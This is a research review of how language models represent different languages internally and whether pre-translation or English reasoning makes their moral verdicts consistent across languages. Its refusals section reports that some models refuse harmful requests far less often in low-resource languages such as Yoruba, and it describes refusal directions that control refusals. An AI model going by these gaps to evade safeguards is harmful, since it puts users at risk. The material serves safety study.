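Removing English from the training text is a better way to separate the two readings. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke its computation down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then scored how evenly each feature was active across languages, from 0 for activity in a single language to 1 for equal activity in all of them. The scores were low in the early layers, peaked in layers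 5 and 6 of 12, and fell towards the output. Models with up to 90% English in their training text showed the same pattern.

So a shared space can form without any English. But more English in the training text increased the overlap between other languages' features and English features, from 77% when the text was 20% English to 84% when it was 90% English. These models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the researchers caution that production models may work differently, although Llama 3.2 1B had a similar profile.

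The best evidence from a commercial model comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Features for smallness and for opposites combined to activate features for largeness, while a separate group tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages.

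The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym edit worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, which pushed the model well outside its usual state. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

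English still had an advantage in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but mostly at the output. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on additional language-specific features. This would explain much of what the logit lens shows. The lens connects a hidden state directly to the output words and skips the remaining layers, where the model turns a shared concept into French or Chinese, so it would show English even if the concept itself were language-neutral.

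Overall, the evidence suggests that models process other languages in a shared space rather than in English. In models trained mostly on English, that space is biased towards English, and the steering results of Schut and colleagues suggest that the bias may sometimes affect more than the choice of output word. How far it extends probably depends on the model and the task.

### Reasoning models

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a reasoning model's work happens before it appears in the trace. They gave three sizes of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model school maths problems in 11 languages and made each model reason in the language of the question. They then cut the traces short at different points and asked for the answer immediately.

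The largest model solved about a fifth of the problems on its first attempt without any trace in languages such as English, French and Chinese. To measure unwritten reasoning across all the cuts, the researchers discounted the accuracy at each cut by how often the correct answer was already in the visible text. This score was 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems it was close to zero in every language. Some of the early answers were memorised. When the researchers changed a number in problems that the models had solved without a trace, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time, although roughly a tenth of the changes did not affect the answer.

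Liu and colleagues then avoided the lens's bias towards English words by using problems whose answers were numbers, which look the same in every language. They used the lens to follow the rank of the correct number from layer to layer, and the curves were very similar in all 11 languages. They also found that hidden states in well-resourced languages resembled the English ones more than those in Swahili or Telugu did. German states resembled English ones even on problems the model got wrong, so the resemblance wasn't simply a result of reaching the same answer. They interpret this as a pathway centred on English. But German states would also resemble English ones if the model used a common space for both languages and only partly used it for Swahili.

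Changing the language of the trace may also change the latent language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) took a version of Qwen 3 with extra Japanese training and trained it to write all its reasoning in Japanese. On English science questions, the lens gave similar curves for both models until the last few layers, where only the original turned to English. On inspection, the new model's earlier layers also seemed to contain more Japanese and less Chinese, so Jinnai does not regard the change as superficial. However, the two languages share too many characters to measure this reliably, and the test covered only the first token of each trace.

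None of these studies used moral dilemmas. The closest is a small set of questions that Zhong and colleagues used to test whether a latent language brings its own culture with it. One question asked, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan (April). On such questions, the middle layers first favoured answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the answer that fitted the language of the question.

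## If languages share an internal route, why do answers still differ?

Two questions in different languages can look alike in a model's middle layers and still get different verdicts. For the verdicts to match, the model must also interpret both questions correctly, reach a decision that doesn't depend on their language, and put that decision into words without changing it. Experiments have found failures at each step. Most of these experiments used maths or factual questions, because a known right answer makes errors easier to locate.

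### Misreading the question

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much goes wrong at the start. They gave school maths problems in ten languages to Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes its reasoning mostly in English. It solved 96.5% of the problems in English and 29.3% in Swahili. On one Swahili problem, the model wrote that the wording was confusing and then ignored a condition about one bad orange.

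The researchers then started each trace with a correct English translation of the problem, and accuracy in Swahili rose to 88.0%. Most of the Swahili failures therefore came from misreading the problem rather than from bad reasoning. The same step raised accuracy in German only from 88.0% to 89.6%, so misreading matters much less in languages the model handles well.

An English reasoning trace only partly explains this. Lasbordes and colleagues gave English questions to the models they had trained to reason in other languages. Every model did better on these than on questions in its own reasoning language, although the extra training had included no English. The advantage was about four times as large for the Swahili model as for the models trained on European languages.

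If a model misses a condition when it reads a moral dilemma in a language other than English, it may judge an act the person in the dilemma never committed. Its verdict would then differ from the English one even if its values were the same in both languages.

### Language information that stays with the content

The activation patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues showed that a model's output language and the concept it expresses can change independently. They suggest picturing a hidden state as the sum of two parts:

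*h* = *z*(concept) + *z*(language)

The same concept can then have the same first part in every language. But the later layers receive the sum of both parts. They can't choose words in the right language without the second part, which could also influence the verdict.

The language remains easy to detect even where the content looks shared. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) identified the language from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. That doesn't prove the model uses this information to choose its answers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, provides more direct evidence. Different languages activated some of the same features, but the overlap was much smaller among the features that most affected the answers.

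Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) linked language-specific processing to inconsistent answers in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, covering reading comprehension in 122 languages, general knowledge in 15 and common sense in 10. With the logit lens, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the question's own language with that of the same choices in English:

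log [*p*(choices in the question's language) / *p*(choices in English)]

A positive value means the intermediate layers are closer to the question's language than to English. The researchers measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the choices in two languages.

Languages with higher values generally had less consistent answers. In the smallest Qwen model, the correlation between value and consistency was −0.4 for reading comprehension and −0.9 for common sense, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. In the largest, it was zero for reading comprehension but still −0.9 for common sense.

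The method may exaggerate this relationship. Words in less common scripts often take many tokens, and the later tokens of a word are easy to predict from the earlier ones. This could raise the value for languages that the model handles badly for other reasons.

Lim and colleagues therefore also steered the models by shifting their hidden states toward English. They used the average difference between the hidden states for 50 questions in English and for the same questions in another language. In the smallest Gemma model, this made the answers to new questions in that language more accurate and more consistent with the English ones. Shifting the hidden states away from English had the opposite effect.

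Steering towards English helped larger models less. On two of the three tests, it seemed to make Qwen 2.5 32B more consistent but less accurate. On moral dilemmas, such a loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. Lim and colleagues warn that using English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks might reinforce cultural bias.

It is unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. In Lim and colleagues' study, larger models were more accurate but hardly more consistent, and their intermediate layers were closer to the question's language. Anthropic, by contrast, found that larger models share more circuitry between languages. The two results may be compatible, since Anthropic counted features active in several languages, while Lim and colleagues measured which language's words the hidden states most resembled.

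### Answers that change in the last layers

A model can also reach the right answer internally but output a wrong one. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, for example, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto.

They tested Llama 2 in 12 languages and a small version of BLOOM in seven, using 2,619 facts. When a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, the correct answer typically ranked high in the middle layers until a wrong one overtook it near the final layer.

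To fix this, the researchers replaced the last few layers with a simple linear function for each language, fitted to questions the model had answered correctly. Llama 2's average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, which means it made about a sixth fewer errors. The last layers therefore cause some of the problem, but many of the other errors probably start earlier.

*PolyFact* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in a model that retrieved "London" but did not produce the Spanish form, "Londres". Training for consistency reduced the problem. Kang and colleagues found almost no loss at this stage, probably because their model had already written its answer in the trace, often as a number that needed no translation.

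On cultural questions, the late layers may select a different answer instead of expressing a correct one badly. Resck and colleagues tracked across the layers how often Llama 3.1 8B favoured the country stereotypically associated with the question's language, such as Mexico for Spanish. These answers became much more common in the later layers, at about the point where the model's answer settled, but the association between language and country could have entered the computation earlier.

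Colours are a simpler example of late divergence. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared how models arrange the same colours relative to one another in different languages. The arrangements were most alike in the early layers. By the last layers, their similarity fell to between 0.29 and 0.56, depending on the model. The study attributes this drop partly to differences in how cultures name colours.

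Asking a question in a particular language does not reliably produce a local answer either. According to *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models often have local knowledge that they don't use when the language is the only clue to where the user is from. Adding a single vector at one fairly late layer made their answers more local, though less so than stating the context in the prompt. So neither the shared middle layers nor the language-specific later ones guarantee the answer a local user would expect.

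### Does similarity to English predict success?

If a shared representation produces correct answers, a model should do better on the individual questions it represents most like their English versions. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can you map it to English?* with a measure they call the Discriminative Alignment Index.

The example is a story that begins "I am a cat" and ends with either "Meow!" or "Woof!", with both versions translated into French. The item counts as aligned if the model's hidden state for each English version is more similar to the hidden state for its French translation than to the one for the French version with the other ending. A stricter index also requires each version to be more similar to its translation than to the version in the same language with the other ending.

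The researchers took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and compared those it also got right in another language with those it got wrong. In 30 of 33 comparisons, alignment was more common among the questions it got right in both languages, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

The index therefore doesn't reliably predict any one answer. In a test with Hindi stories, the model chose the right ending 84% of the time. In layer 14, 93% of the stories were aligned by the basic index, so the model must have chosen the wrong ending for some aligned stories. Only 65% were aligned by the strict index, so the model must have chosen the right ending for at least 19% of all the stories without that alignment. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) also suggests that similar representations may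 be necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers.

Ravisankar and colleagues also tested whether a lack of alignment causes errors. They took 148 reading questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied a hidden state from the English run into the Italian one. At layer 14, this corrected 69% of the answers. Some of these corrections might have come from copying a signal for the right answer letter, so the researchers repeated the test with unrelated English questions that had the same answer letter. For 41% of the Italian questions, only the hidden state from the matching English question corrected the answer.

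This is good evidence that the content of the English representation can correct a wrong answer. However, the researchers selected questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian, so the experiment cannot show how copying from English would affect questions that the model gets right only in Italian, or dilemmas where neither verdict is simply correct.

### Refusals

A refusal direction is a vector in a model's hidden states. The further a request's hidden state lies along this vector, the more likely the model is to refuse. Researchers can estimate the direction from requests in one language and check whether it also controls refusals in others.

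Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. The direction they found in English also controlled refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai transferred just as well. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model already reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

Yet the same models, unmodified, refused harmful requests at very different rates across languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of them in English, 71% in Korean and 17% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal even though the languages share a mechanism for refusing.

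In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026), Ivanova repeated the study with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction affected refusals in all three languages, and the Belarusian one also transferred broadly. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that the degree of transfer depends on how well the model already refuses in the source language.

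Ivanova used the English direction to make the model more cautious, which stopped nearly all harmful replies in Belarusian but only about half in Bashkir and Tajik. The study covers one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and relies on machine translations that Ivanova checked through related languages or loanwords, so poor translation could explain part of the weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik.

### Values learned from Chinese

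Values can also transfer from languages other than English. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) covers twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. It uses thousands of dilemmas based on Chinese news reports. In each dilemma, one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain.

For each value, the researchers built a steering vector from a model's hidden states for Chinese options that upheld the value and Chinese options that didn't. The vector made models agree more with the option that upheld the value in Chinese, and also in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' representations of values are partly shared across these languages.

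However, steering did not always bring the languages closer together. The main comparison covered four of the six languages and scored how strongly each model agreed with the options that upheld the values:

| Model | Lowest and highest scores before steering | Lowest and highest scores after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 89.0 (Chinese), 93.7 (English) | 94.6 (Chinese), 96.9 (English) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.3 (Russian), 91.8 (Japanese) | 87.8 (Russian), 92.1 (Japanese) |
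| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 (Russian), 88.5 (English) | 92.0 (Chinese), 99.8 (Russian) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (Chinese), 91.4 (Russian) | 83.4 (Chinese), 93.2 (Russian) |

All the scores rose, but the gap between languages narrowed clearly only in Qwen 3 and Mistral. In Llama it grew slightly, because Russian went from lowest to highest. Answers to individual dilemmas could also have flipped without showing up in these averages.

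The transfer also does not prove that the models share specifically Chinese values across languages. The rejected option usually favoured short-term or personal gain, so the vectors may partly represent a general preference for duty over self-interest, which models could learn from texts in any language.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, a study of political bias, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that languages share internal representations. They argue that the same political position can correspond to different directions in a model's hidden states, depending on the language. Before steering a model, they therefore rotate each language's hidden states to align them with the English ones.

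A shared internal route allows a value learned in one language to affect answers in another, but does not guarantee an equal effect, or any effect. Developers who train or steer a model in English still need to test its value judgments in every other language they plan to support.

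## Does translating questions into English make answers more consistent?

Pre-translation avoids many of these problems because the model receives only English text. Whether two users get the same answer then depends on the translator as well as the model.

### The pipeline

A service that pre-translates has to first detect the user's language. It then translates the message into English, gives the model only the English text, and translates the answer back.

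The translator can be a separate system, such as Google Translate or Meta's NLLB, trained on large collections of texts paired with their translations. The language model can also do the translating, which is called self-translation. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested this method. The model first translates the question into English, guided by four sample translations, and then receives the translation as a new question. This needs no second system but takes longer than answering directly.

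Models differ in how well they translate, especially with casual writing, which people tend to use when describing personal problems. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating texts into another language and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2 on average and 80.3 on informal text, while Qwen 3.5 397B scored 73.8 and 45.0.

A quicker variant of self-translation puts every step into one reply. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* told the model, in the user's language, to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. However, the original question stays in the prompt, so its language can still affect the answer.

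Selective pre-translation has the same weakness. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divides a prompt into the instruction, the text to work on, any worked examples and the requested output. Each part can be in English or the original language, which gives 16 combinations for prompts with examples and eight for prompts without. For instance, a service might write the instruction in English but leave a Hindi news article in Hindi.

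### What the method can guarantee

Suppose a Spanish speaker and a Swahili speaker ask the same question, and the model sees only the English translations. Their answers can differ in substance only if at least one of these things happens:

- Translation changes the meaning of the Spanish question.
- Translation changes the meaning of the Swahili question.
- The model answers differently when it gets two English wordings of the same question.
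- Translation changes the meaning of an answer on the way back.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related. This gives an upper bound on disagreement:

*P*(answers differ) ≤ *P*(Spanish question altered) + *P*(Swahili question altered) + *P*(model varies) + *P*(an answer altered)

Suppose the translator alters 2% of Spanish questions and 15% of Swahili ones, the model answers differently on 3% of equivalent wordings, and translating the answers back alters an answer in 2% of cases across both languages. A Spanish-speaking user and a Swahili-speaking user who ask the same questions will then get different answers at most 2 + 15 + 3 + 2 = 22% of the time.

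The true rate would probably be lower. Two errors can affect the same question, and if all four events were independent, at least one would occur in about 21% of cases. More importantly, many errors leave the verdict unchanged. For example, a translator might write "nephew" instead of "cousin" in a dilemma where the family relationship makes no difference.

But a bound of 22% doesn't guarantee that pre-translation improves consistency. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 15.6% of its verdicts between English and Chinese in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which had no translation step between user and model. A pipeline serving those two languages would need a bound below 15.6% to guarantee an improvement. English speakers' messages need no translation, so only translation errors on the Chinese side and the model's own variation would count toward that bound.

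Translation errors depend heavily on the language and the text. In one example from *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, a Japanese user asked which company built the Preconsa district. The model wrote the name as "Prikon" in its English translation and then replied that it could find no information. English and Chinese moral dilemmas seem to translate better. Li and colleagues estimated the average bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations, compared with more than 1.6 for the effects they were studying. Two native Chinese speakers also checked a sample and found the moral framing intact. But errors can cancel out in an average, so the estimate doesn't show how many individual dilemmas changed.

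The 3% used for the model's own variation is the noise floor for English and may be too low. Replacing it with 26%, the lowest rate in Kumar's audit of small open models, raises the bound from 22% to 45%. Levy Yeyati and colleagues showed, using a paraphrased political questionnaire, that larger models are also sensitive to wording.

Back-translation can also change how strong an answer sounds. In a check for *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a model rated other models' answers both in the original language and in English translation. It rated the English versions as more favourable to limiting rights, and its ratings of them were more extreme. The rating model may judge English text differently from text in other languages, so translation isn't necessarily the cause.

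The bound also doesn't measure whether the shared answer is right. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree. It translated the question correctly, but answered in English that it was the University of Buenos Aires, when it was actually the National University of La Plata.

### Why studies of accuracy disagree

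Most research on pre-translation asks whether it makes answers more accurate, and the results conflict.

Etxaniz and colleagues found that language models scored higher when they translated questions into English themselves before answering. They tested seven base models, which had no training in following instructions, on common sense, logical inference, paraphrases and school maths. Every model's average score rose, by only 0.3 points for the smallest, a version of XGLM, but by 3.5 points for the largest, LLaMA 30B, which went from 43.1% to 46.6%. Using a separate translator worked better still, although its advantage shrank as the models grew. These models were weak by later standards. Even with its own translations, LLaMA 30B scored only 59.0%, up from 56.7%, on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing scores 50%. The test questions were also human translations,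 mostly of English originals, which may make them easier to translate into English than text that people write in their own language.

Stronger models benefit less from translation into English. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) found that Google's largest PaLM model solved maths problems about as well without translation as with it, even in Bengali and Swahili, provided that it wrote out its steps. *Breaking the Language Barrier* (2024) compared the two approaches in PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, on six tests covering 108 languages. The larger PaLM 2 model did consistently better without translation in 94 of those languages.

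*Pre-translation vs. direct inference in multilingual LLM applications* (Goldenberg and Aizenberg, 2024) reports that pre-translation was consistently better in seven languages, including Lingala, Oromo and Tigrinya, which have little training data. But direct inference did better in over 85% of low-resource languages, so a shortage of data alone doesn't make translation worthwhile. Average scores can also be misleading. On one reading test, the smaller PaLM 2 model averaged higher with direct inference because of large gains in Chinese and Thai, yet pre-translation did better in more languages.

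Mondshine and colleagues provide the fullest comparison. They tested selective pre-translation, in which each part of a prompt is either translated into English or left as it is, and tried every combination in 35 languages. They mainly used GPT-3.5, with 250 examples per language for each task. The best combination beat full pre-translation in 92% of languages and direct inference in 90%. But both of those methods were among the combinations, so the best one could never do worse than either. Picking the highest of up to 24 scores on a small test also favours combinations that scored well by chance. A service that chose one combination in advance therefore couldn't count on it winning that often.

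Their results are more informative about the difference between tasks. Comparing full pre-translation with direct inference for GPT-3.5 gives a clear pattern:

| Task | Languages in which pre-translation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 10 of 10 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9 of 11 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 3 of 11 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 1 of 11 |

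In Hindi, for example, pre-translation scored higher than direct inference on judging sentences (about 0.59 against 0.40) but lower on finding answers in a passage (about 0.29 against 0.62).

The way researchers score the last two tasks explains part of the conflict. The correct answer is an exact phrase from the original passage, so a right answer can lose points if translation out of English changes its wording. Goldenberg and Aizenberg dealt with this by also translating everything into English before scoring. PaLM 2 still did better with direct inference, so scoring can't explain the whole conflict. The models must also differ, because both projects used the same collection of news summaries, yet GPT-3.5 did better with pre-translation and the larger PaLM 2 without it.

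A moral verdict is more like judging a sentence than finding a phrase in a passage, because "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is easy to translate back. GPT-3.5's losses on passages are therefore a poor guide to how pre-translation would affect verdicts, though they are more relevant to advice that depends on the exact wording of a contract or a message. Questions about local customs are a separate case, and *CulturALL* (2026) reports a score of 36.4% on English translations of questions rooted in a particular culture, 8.08% lower than on the original wording.

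Translation can still help newer models recall facts. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using single-reply self-translation. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.2% on widely documented facts, and from 38.4% to 47.6% on facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the test languages. Much of the improvement came from writing more before answering. When the models reasoned in the language of the question, they reached 62.1% and 44.6%, so English added about four points on the first group of facts and three on the second.

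### Accuracy and agreement

A gain in accuracy puts only loose limits on disagreement. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly in one language and *q* in another, the share that it gets right in exactly one of them lies between

|*p* − *q*| and min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*)

On the widely documented facts, accuracy in Japanese rose from 39.3% to 67.2% with self-translation, while accuracy in English stayed at 66.5%. These nearly equal scores don't show that the answers became consistent, because the model may have been right on different questions in each language. If the questions were the same in both languages, the model could have been right in only one language on anywhere from 27% to 94% of them before the change, and on anywhere from 1% to 66% afterwards. Moral dilemmas have no accuracy scores, so even these limits can't be calculated for them.

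A more accurate model can be less consistent across languages. In *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, GPT-4o was much more accurate than two Gemma models on two difficult exams but less consistent.

Training a model to match its English answers, rather than translating the questions, can also make it more consistent but less accurate. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer a translation of their English answer whenever it differed from their answer in another language. They then measured how similarly each model ranked the possible answers in different languages. On academic and professional questions, training Gemma 3 on English and one other language at a time raised consistency by 5.3 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8. For Qwen 2.5, consistency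 fell by 7.9 points and accuracy by 11.3. On a test of simple facts, where the model chose between words rather than letters such as A or B, the same method raised both scores for Qwen by more than 13 points.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* separates the consistency gained through better accuracy from the rest. It tested consistency when the model chose a language, translated the question into it and answered there, but not when the model always used English. Agreement between languages rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. The improvement in accuracy alone would have raised it to 66.4%, so about four fifths of the gain came from getting more facts right. The remaining four points or so are probably a better guide to what translation could do for dilemmas, although users would also benefit if translation stopped the model from misreading the dilemmas they describe.

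The most direct evidence on agreement comes from agents. Mukherjee and colleagues compared four models with and without a translation tool they could use while carrying out tasks. Agents without the tool take fewer steps, and short sequences of steps tend to look more alike, so the researchers compared sequences of the same length. Removing the tool lowered agreement between languages in the three models that had relied on it heavily, so going through English had made those agents more consistent. Removing it had no consistent effect in the model that used it least. But the researchers measured which steps the agents took, and an agent can follow the same steps in two languages without making the same value judgments.

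### Values and refusals

A direct test for values would translate the same dilemmas into English from several languages, then compare the flip rate with those for direct inference and reworded English. None of the accuracy studies above did this. Several studies gave models the same dilemma in English and in other languages, which shows what pre-translation would change.

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) used 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in English and 12 other languages. Each model had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the issue, for example through a mediator or a compromise.

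| Condition | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question in another language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Question in English, model told that it is a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

If pre-translation worked perfectly, people writing in the other languages would get the English pattern. For the averages to move that far, at least 6% of the recommendations would have to change, mostly towards confrontation. The true share could be much higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

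A service might try to preserve the local pattern by telling the model which language the user speaks. The last row suggests this would do little, because the native-speaker instruction closed only about a third of the gap in confrontation. Won and Hu did not ask speakers of these languages which advice they preferred, so the results don't show that the English pattern is worse.

Some evidence suggests that models' answers in English may be closer to human judgment. Farid and colleagues found that the advantage of English on UniMoral generally held even for dilemmas from a Chinese source. The models must have read those dilemmas in translation, which makes the comparison close to a test of pre-translation. However, a higher score in English doesn't mean that translations from Chinese, Hindi and Arabic would all produce the same verdict.

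Translation has more room to make refusals consistent in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which refuses harmful requests far less often in Yoruba than in English. Even an imperfect translator could bring the two rates much closer together. A model whose refusals barely depend on language has little to gain. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that translating different parts of a harmful request hardly changed how often GPT-5.4-mini refused, but had a larger effect on a Mistral model's refusal rate.

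## Does reasoning in English make moral judgements more consistent?

Reasoning in English avoids the errors of a separate translator, but the model still reads the question in its original language, so it can misread the question or let the wording affect its verdict.

### Why the traces are in English

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, and most models start with far more practice in English. Jinnai rewarded Qwen 3 8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese, all on tasks that called for it. A version with extra Japanese pre-training switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

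Asking for another language in the prompt often fails too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, told open models to think in the language of the question. When the questions were in Bengali or Yoruba, at most a fifth of each model's reasoning was in that language. Starting the reasoning with a ready-made sentence in the target language worked much better but often lowered accuracy. On Swahili questions, Qwen 3 14B's reasoning went from 2% to 96% Swahili, while its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. Part of that loss may come from the ready-made sentence itself, since an English one lowered the model's accuracy on English questions from 77% to 71%.

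### The cost in accuracy

These tests probably exaggerate how much worse models do when they reason in languages other than English, because the models had little training in doing so. Lasbordes and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training pairs of models on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning traces in the user's language and the other with traces in English. The English-reasoning models scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across five languages. The gap was widest on competition maths, at 5 to 7 points in four of the languages and 12 in Swahili, and it almost disappeared on coding.

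The researchers then closed much of the gap without further training. They had found that training changed the middle layers in similar ways in every language, so they copied a block of these layers from a model trained entirely in English into each of the models trained in other languages. Those models still reasoned in their own languages. This "layer swap" closed the whole gap in Spanish, more than 80% of it in French and German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese.

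Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, found a similar gap with reinforcement learning. They trained nine small models in up to 11 languages, rewarding reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model, and the gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The advantage of English is therefore usually modest once a model has practised reasoning in the other language. Reasoning in English can also introduce translation errors.

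Moral questions may differ from maths. Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, compared with 88.3% for the model it was built from. It also scored lower on judgements from English-speaking countries translated into Japanese, at 72.2% compared with 75.9%. Because both scores fell, Jinnai suspects that training mainly on maths and code weakened the model's social judgement in general.

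### Separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning

Li and colleagues changed the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, whereas most studies change them together. They used the 847 English forum dilemmas described earlier and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test, which they rewrote as first-person stories. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine reasoning models then judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly, under all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

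If *Y*(*s*, *r*) is the share of narrators a model condemns when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, the effect of the reasoning language is

½ ( |*Y*(English, Chinese) − *Y*(English, English)| + |*Y*(Chinese, Chinese) − *Y*(Chinese, English)| )

The effect of the story language is the same calculation with the story changing and the reasoning fixed. The vertical bars mean that shifts towards leniency and towards harshness both count as positive. Averaged over the nine models, the reasoning language had about twice the effect:

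| Dilemmas | Effect of reasoning language | Effect of story language |
|---|---|---|
| English forum | 7.16 points | 3.46 points |
| Chinese test | 6.88 points | 3.34 points |

Reasoning in Chinese generally made the verdicts more lenient. The effect ranged from under 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to more than 20 for the Chinese model Ernie 4.5. Li and colleagues repeated the forum test on eight models with Google Translate and got similar averages of 7.79 and 3.35 points, so the result doesn't depend on one translator.

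When the story was in Chinese and the prompt asked for reasoning in English, six of the nine models complied at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 complied about three quarters of the time. Ernie complied on 37% of the forum dilemmas and on none of the Chinese ones. Among the six compliant models, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.2 points and that of the story language was 3.5, a smaller difference than among all nine.

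Ernie's results also show that the instruction can affect verdicts without changing the language of the trace. On the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie condemned 43.6% of narrators when told to reason in English and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese, although it didn't reason in English in either case. The instruction also told the model that it was a native speaker of the specified language and had to write its output in that language, and either statement could have changed its verdicts.

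Li and colleagues also examined whether the models' moral priorities changed. They had language models rate how strongly each dilemma involved care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and then estimated how much each one predicted condemnation. The order of importance was similar across the language conditions, with a mean correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that changing the language makes models harsher or more lenient without changing their priorities. But the order was estimated across hundreds of dilemmas, so the verdict on any one of them could still change with the language.

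### How much English reasoning narrows the gap

Testing English reasoning as a pivot means comparing how a model judges an English story and a Chinese story when it reasons in English about both. The table compares this with reasoning in each story's own language. Each figure is the difference in condemnation rates between the two languages, in percentage points, calculated from the rates Li and colleagues report for each model.

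| Model | Forum dilemmas, native reasoning | Forum dilemmas, English reasoning | Chinese dilemmas, native reasoning | Chinese dilemmas, English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 24.0 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 5.6 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
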